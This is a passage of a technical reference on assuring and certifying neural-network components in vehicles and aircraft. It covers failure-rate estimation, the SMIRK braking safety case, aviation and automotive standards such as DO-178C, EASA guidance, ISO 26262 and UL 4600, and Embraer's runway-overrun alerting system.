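The published upper confidence limits also look too low. For the main example, the table gives an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%. With that variance, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.88%. The published numbers would match the formula if the "variance" column actually contains standard deviations.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and estimate the operational profile from the compressed data. They then test small regions around randomly selected images. These regions do not cover scenes unlike any in the data.

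Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images, lowered the simulated underwater robot's estimated failure rate. On a real ground vehicle that recognizes traffic signs, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that it may have made the detector less reliable overall. Engineers also need a safety target to judge whether a failure rate is low enough. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues suggest using the performance of human divers or remote operators, but note that there may not be enough historical data on it.

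Zhao and colleagues address a different question, namely how much confidence a period of failure-free operation justifies. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited belief about the failure rate and assumes the worst case that is compatible with it. Suppose that the development process makes engineers 90% sure that a network fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and that the case needs at most one failure in 1,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if they are right and just above 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. After n uses without a failure, their confidence that the network meets the target is at least

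0.9 · 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 · 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 · 0.999ⁿ).

After 3,000 uses, the engineers' confidence is 99.3%. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, it would be about 94%, so the result depends on how well they can justify their initial belief. The method also assumes that uses are independent and that neither the network nor its surroundings change. After an update, engineers can't simply keep counting from the old total.

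### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an automatic braking system, along with the code and data. They believe it was the first application of AMLAS that didn't involve its inventors. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and carries a warning never to use it in a real vehicle.

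SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a detection network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike its training data. Ordinary code then checks that the result is plausible before the car brakes.

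The assurance case consists of 34 documents, even though the operational design domain is very narrow. The domain allows speeds up to 70 kilometers per hour in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The hazard analysis found two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. Borg and colleagues rated the first as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That rating depends on an attentive driver, the safeguard that failed in Tempe. They rated unnecessary braking as almost uncontrollable.

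The top claim is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements within the operational design domain. Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 withheld images. The table lists the limits that Borg and colleagues used in the test report.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
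| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding an anomaly detector solved this, but it also made misses within 50 meters almost 18 times as frequent. SMIRK's assurance case treats the two networks as one component, so the tests measured this effect, which could have gone unnoticed if each network had its own case.

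In the detailed results, the anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 of them images of men. The only man in the withheld data was a road worker, a type of pedestrian that did not appear in the training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly from then on, so one wrong rejection could keep the car from braking for a road worker at all. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most difficult group, mainly because the detector struggles with them at long distances.

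They also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a high speed, occurs at least once. The car started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters away. In 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes and similar objects, the car never braked unnecessarily. The system also passed variations of all these scenarios. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, the results would be compatible with the car failing to brake in up to 11% of encounters.

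Borg and colleagues conclude that they have provided sufficient evidence for SMIRK's narrow domain. They leave open how the case would change for a real vehicle or for a car with several assistance systems. They gave all pedestrians the same radar signature, and the simulated roads contain only what the researchers put there. The requirements exclude deliberate attacks.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also applied such methods to the trajectory-prediction network in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. An engineer who combined a detector like SMIRK's with such a predictor would still have to support claims like G5 to G9. SMIRK's position errors, for example, stayed within 5.4 centimeters in 99% of cases, but the largest was 12.8 centimeters, above the 9 that G2 allows.

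### Driving models that take instructions

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues propose patterns, or reusable pieces of argument, for vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and output driving actions and explanations. A passenger could give such a car an unsafe instruction, such as telling it to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

The RAISE approach extends the usual hazard analysis. For nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, the analysis covers what a dangerous instruction could cause and what should happen after a safe one. One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts appropriate ones. The case needs both because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but would not reach its destination.

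RAISE was applied to SimLingo, a driving model analyzed in the CARLA simulator. This part of the case splits the claims by driving situation instead of by component, which suits a single model that does everything from perception to action. But passengers can phrase instructions in countless ways and combine several requests, so tests in nine situations cover only a small part of the instructions the model may receive.

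*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why traditional safety cases are insufficient for general-purpose AI. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and the system owner may have no control over an outside supplier's updates to the model. The paper's templates therefore include comparative claims, such as "no worse than the current process", and ways to renew a case after an update. Its case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, not a vehicle.

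An outside update makes G9 much harder to satisfy, because the system's owner may not know the evidence is out of date. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing the whole system around an evolving assurance case and moving some checks from development into operation. Its example is an autonomous underwater vehicle whose safety controller has formal proofs.

### Objections and replies

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms of assurance cases from earlier literature: there is too little guidance on constructing good arguments, and the cases are prone to confirmation bias, depend on the regulatory culture around them, and don't capture confidence and uncertainty well.

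Confirmation bias is a risk because the people who write the case want the system approved. RAISE's published algorithm shows how it can arise. For each of the lowest goals in the tree, the algorithm searches the system's documents for suitable evidence, but it has no separate step to search for evidence against the goal.

Assurance 2.0, an approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to counter this by making the search for defeaters part of the work. Developers record the doubts that remain and consider how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, if SMIRK's 25 scenarios were random tests, a system that fails to brake in 0.1% of encounters would have about a 98% chance of passing them all, and one that fails in 5% would have about a 28% chance. Passing therefore favors the better system by a factor of only 3.5. This calculation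 helps developers recognize weak evidence, but it can't help them find a defeater that nobody thought of.

The methods of Zhao, Dong and their colleagues partly answer the objection about confidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also respond to it with the confidence score for their automated parking system, whose earlier safety case had no numerical measure of confidence. All these numbers depend on assumptions, so a case that includes them also needs claims about the assumptions. Dong and colleagues provide argument templates for such claims.

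Developers can also adjust a claim until the available evidence supports it. A discrepancy in SMIRK's documents shows why reviewers should check for this. One requirement allows the component to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% meets the report's limit but not the requirement's. The discrepancy may be a mistake, and it was visible only because Borg and colleagues published everything. Setting the limits before testing and recording every later change would make such differences easier to find.

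Reviewers may miss flaws in an assurance case because it is so long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues cite a safety case for air traffic control that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning, and they usually know the system less well than its developers.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to instruct GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Newer models may do better, especially at comparing a requirement with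 the limit in a test report, but a model given only the documents cannot directly check whether the simulated road worker looks like a real one.

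## What certification rules require

An authority that reads an assurance case has to decide whether to approve a product, and no authority certifies a neural network separately. In Europe and the United States, aviation authorities issue a type certificate for the design of a whole aircraft, and they must approve a new onboard system as a change to that design. European authorities approve a type of car before its maker can sell it, while American carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a stated use.

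A proof about a network is one item in a certification application. For a new aircraft system, the applicant must also supply a hazard analysis, system requirements, evidence about the other software and the electronics, tests under heat, vibration and lightning, flight tests, and instructions for crews and mechanics.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, every catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people.

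The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together to cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

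| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every statement and branch, and every condition that can change a branch |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every statement and branch |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D | No rule |

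Testing alone can't demonstrate the failure rate in the top row, one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing it with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in the early 1990s.

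For electronics and mechanical parts, engineers avoid the problem by measuring the much higher failure rates of single parts and calculating how rarely redundant parts all fail. Software doesn't wear out, so they don't give it a failure rate. Instead, they assign it a level based on the worst effect an error could have, and higher levels require more thorough development and checking.

A network fits neither scheme well. It can make mistakes at a measurable rate even when its code is correct, as TaxiNet did with the heading in 30% of images. The safety analysis has to include that rate, and even a small rate per image adds up quickly. A camera network that processes ten images a second handles 3.6 billion images in 100,000 hours, the period listed in the table for major failures. If a mistake on a single image can cause such a failure, the network can be allowed only about one mistake in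 all 3.6 billion. If only a run of mistakes is dangerous, engineers have to show how often such runs occur.

### What DO-178C assumes

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assumes that people design the program and can explain each part of it. The US standards organization RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent, ED-12C. Engineers start from requirements for what the software does, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They have to trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and they shouldn't include code that serves none.

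This doesn't work for a network because its behavior depends on the weights. The same short program can run a good network or a useless one. DO-178C does have rules for data files that change what a program does, under which engineers check the values against requirements. That is easy for a table of maximum speeds, but nobody can say what the 5,000th weight of an ACAS Xu network should be, or which requirement it serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee that is writing a standard for machine learning, identifies this as a gap in the current approach to certification.

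Structural coverage has the opposite problem, since a network passes it too easily. Engineers run tests derived from the requirements and measure which parts of the code they execute. Unexecuted code can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. A simple program for an ACAS Xu network consists of loops that multiply, add, and replace negative results with zero. A single test encounter in which one unit's input is positive and another's is negative runs every statement and takes every branch, so it achieves full coverage of this code even at Level A, and it would do the same if the weights were random.

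Requiring a test for every linear piece of the network would be too strict, because even a small network can have far more pieces than anyone could test. Researchers have proposed intermediate measures, such as the share of units that a set of tests activates. But activating every unit once is weak evidence that combinations of units produce the right advisory.

DO-178C remains useful for the program that runs the network, which can have ordinary bugs such as a wrong loop index. Level D, which applies to software whose errors have only minor effects, requires no structural coverage or low-level requirements, so a network at that level comes much closer to meeting the existing rules.

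### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

When the rules don't cover a new technology, an aviation authority can impose a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did this for small airplanes after applicants proposed systems with deep networks. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is otherwise only guidance.

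The core of that guidance is learning assurance, which grew partly out of two projects that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of vision systems for pilots, completed in 2020 and 2021. For a single network, engineers have to set requirements for its performance and data, show that the data represent the intended operating conditions, and verify that the trained network is robust and works on new data. They then convert it into the form that runs on the aircraft and verify it again, because compression or a different processor can change its outputs.

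At the system level, the applicant has to connect this evidence to the safety assessment. A conference paper by EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask, for example, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data. The paper also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. Uber's arrangement in Tempe, which relied on one operator to catch the software's mistakes, would have been hard to justify on this point.

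EASA classifies systems by the role they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a network by trial and error. The comment period ended on August 12.

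Issue 02 assumes that a network stops learning before approval. Retraining therefore changes the approved design, and engineers have to renew the affected evidence. By contrast, US medical device law allows the FDA to authorize a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer may then retrain a network within that plan without submitting a new application.

EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules, but they are unfinished. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* listed it for 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for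 More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

The engineering association SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), the committee's list of concerns, analyzes why engineers can't rely on the existing standards. The committee's new standard will be called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

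The document is late. In August 2025, after an SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for its working group, WG-114, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

The draft the committee presented in 2025 covers only networks that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and no longer change in operation. It applies up to Level C, so engineers could not use it for a function whose failure may be hazardous or catastrophic. The older collision avoidance system TCAS generally needs Level B software, so a network doing the same job would fall outside the draft. A later edition will add more techniques, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

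The draft applies its rules to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers set requirements for its performance and data, and the severity of a possible failure determines how much evidence they must produce. They also assure the constituent as a single entity. This would suit SMIRK, the automatic braking system whose anomaly detector made its pedestrian detector miss more people, because tests of the whole constituent would include that effect.

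Two suppliers might instead deliver two constituents, one that detects other aircraft and one that predicts their paths, and each supplier could follow the draft separately. The general standards for aircraft systems, which the committee deliberately left unchanged, would then cover how the constituents affect each other. Those standards require engineers to check interfaces and look for common causes of failure. They were not designed for a detector whose small errors give a predictor inputs unlike its training data, so the applicant would have to work out how to test for that.

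### Standards for road vehicles

Four standards matter most for learned components in cars. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera network works poorly in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI. UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products.

| Standard | For a learned component | For the vehicle | For several networks | After a change |
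|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | General software rules, including traceability and coverage | Hazard analysis, an integrity level for each safety goal, a safety case | Analysis of failures that components may share | Analysis of what the change affects; no rules for online learning |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Find its performance limits and the conditions that trigger them | Show that the remaining risk from such conditions is acceptable | Considers their combined effect on driving | Watch for new hazards in operation and repeat the affected analysis |
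| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, suitable data, tests and an assurance argument | Trace the component's errors to hazards of the vehicle | An AI system may contain several models | Monitor the system and renew the assurance after retraining |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Evidence about training data and robustness | A safety case for the whole product, with independent assessment | The case has to cover interactions and shared causes | The case has to stay valid, even if a network's behavior changes after release |

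The Tempe crash shows why ISO 26262 was not enough. Uber's system reported no failure, and the software followed its design when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Under ISO 21448, a design that can't predict a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is itself a hazard that engineers have to find and reduce.

ISO 26262 also makes redundancy attractive. Engineers may divide a requirement at level D, the strictest of its integrity levels A to D, between two components that each meet level B, provided the components are sufficiently independent. The strongly correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues found in similar image classifiers suggest that two camera networks would have difficulty meeting this condition. Aviation has comparable rules, and Dmitriev and colleagues relied on a redundancy argument of this kind for their pair of networks that read airport signs.

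UL 4600 comes closest to covering systems of several networks, because the developer has to make a safety case for the whole product. It lists topics that the safety case must address, but sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't prescribe how to test a network. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same car. None of the four standards is a law, and meeting them doesn't give a manufacturer permission to sell a vehicle.

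### Where a proof counts as evidence

Aviation regulators already accept mathematical proofs about software. Under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must explain why the method is sound, state and justify its assumptions, and show that the result holds for the code that runs on the aircraft. The applicant must still run some tests on the actual computer.

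These conditions would be hard for today's network verifiers to meet, as many of them ignore rounding. The applicant would also have to qualify the verifier, which means showing that engineers can rely on its answers. That would be difficult while even the best verifiers occasionally give wrong answers.

However, DO-178C doesn't require engineers to qualify a tool if they verify its output. If verifiers produced proofs that a small separate program could check, as the competition's organizers want, engineers could qualify that program instead of a large and constantly changing research tool.

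ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software at its two strictest levels but doesn't require it, and UL 4600 leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. EASA's special condition lists robustness guarantees among the challenges that the concept paper addresses. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods for learning assurance, using the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. Under all these rules, a proof can support a claim about a stated set of inputs, but the applicant still has to show that the set and the proved property are the ones that matter for safety.

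### Embraer's runway warning

The clearest certification project so far involves Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), which warns pilots when their aircraft may run off the end of the runway. In December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft in connection with the system's approval.

The restrictions on the system are substantial. It is at Level 1 and can warn the pilots but not act on the controls. Its networks are "frozen", so they don't learn in operation. They are multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered design described at the start of this reference, and Embraer chose them because they calculate quickly and use little memory. The designers of ACAS Xu replaced their lookup table for the same reason.

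In its announcement, ANAC doesn't explain what evidence convinced it, give a failure rate or software level, or mention formal verification. The system's limited role probably made approval easier. If it fails to warn, the pilots still have their usual means of judging the landing. A false warning could make them abort a safe landing or brake too hard, but that is usually much less dangerous than a wrong command to the controls. A network with a few numerical inputs is also far easier to test and verify than one that processes camera images, though ANAC doesn't give the number of inputs.

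In July 2026, EASA approved a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) for Embraer's E2 airliners, after ANAC had approved it (AIN, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, 2026). The system calculates landing performance in real time during the approach and after touchdown (Asian Aviation, *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech*, 2026). This is probably the system with the neural networks, but neither article mentions them, and ANAC didn't name the aircraft model. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the journalist Dubois had expected runway warnings to be among the first AI applications EASA would approve, followed by traffic detection.

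Traffic detection is a harder case because it depends on camera images. Daedalean's PilotEye looks for other aircraft and for hazards such as birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. In October 2025, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, described PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems and reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was working with EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration toward certification at Level C, the highest level that the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard covers.
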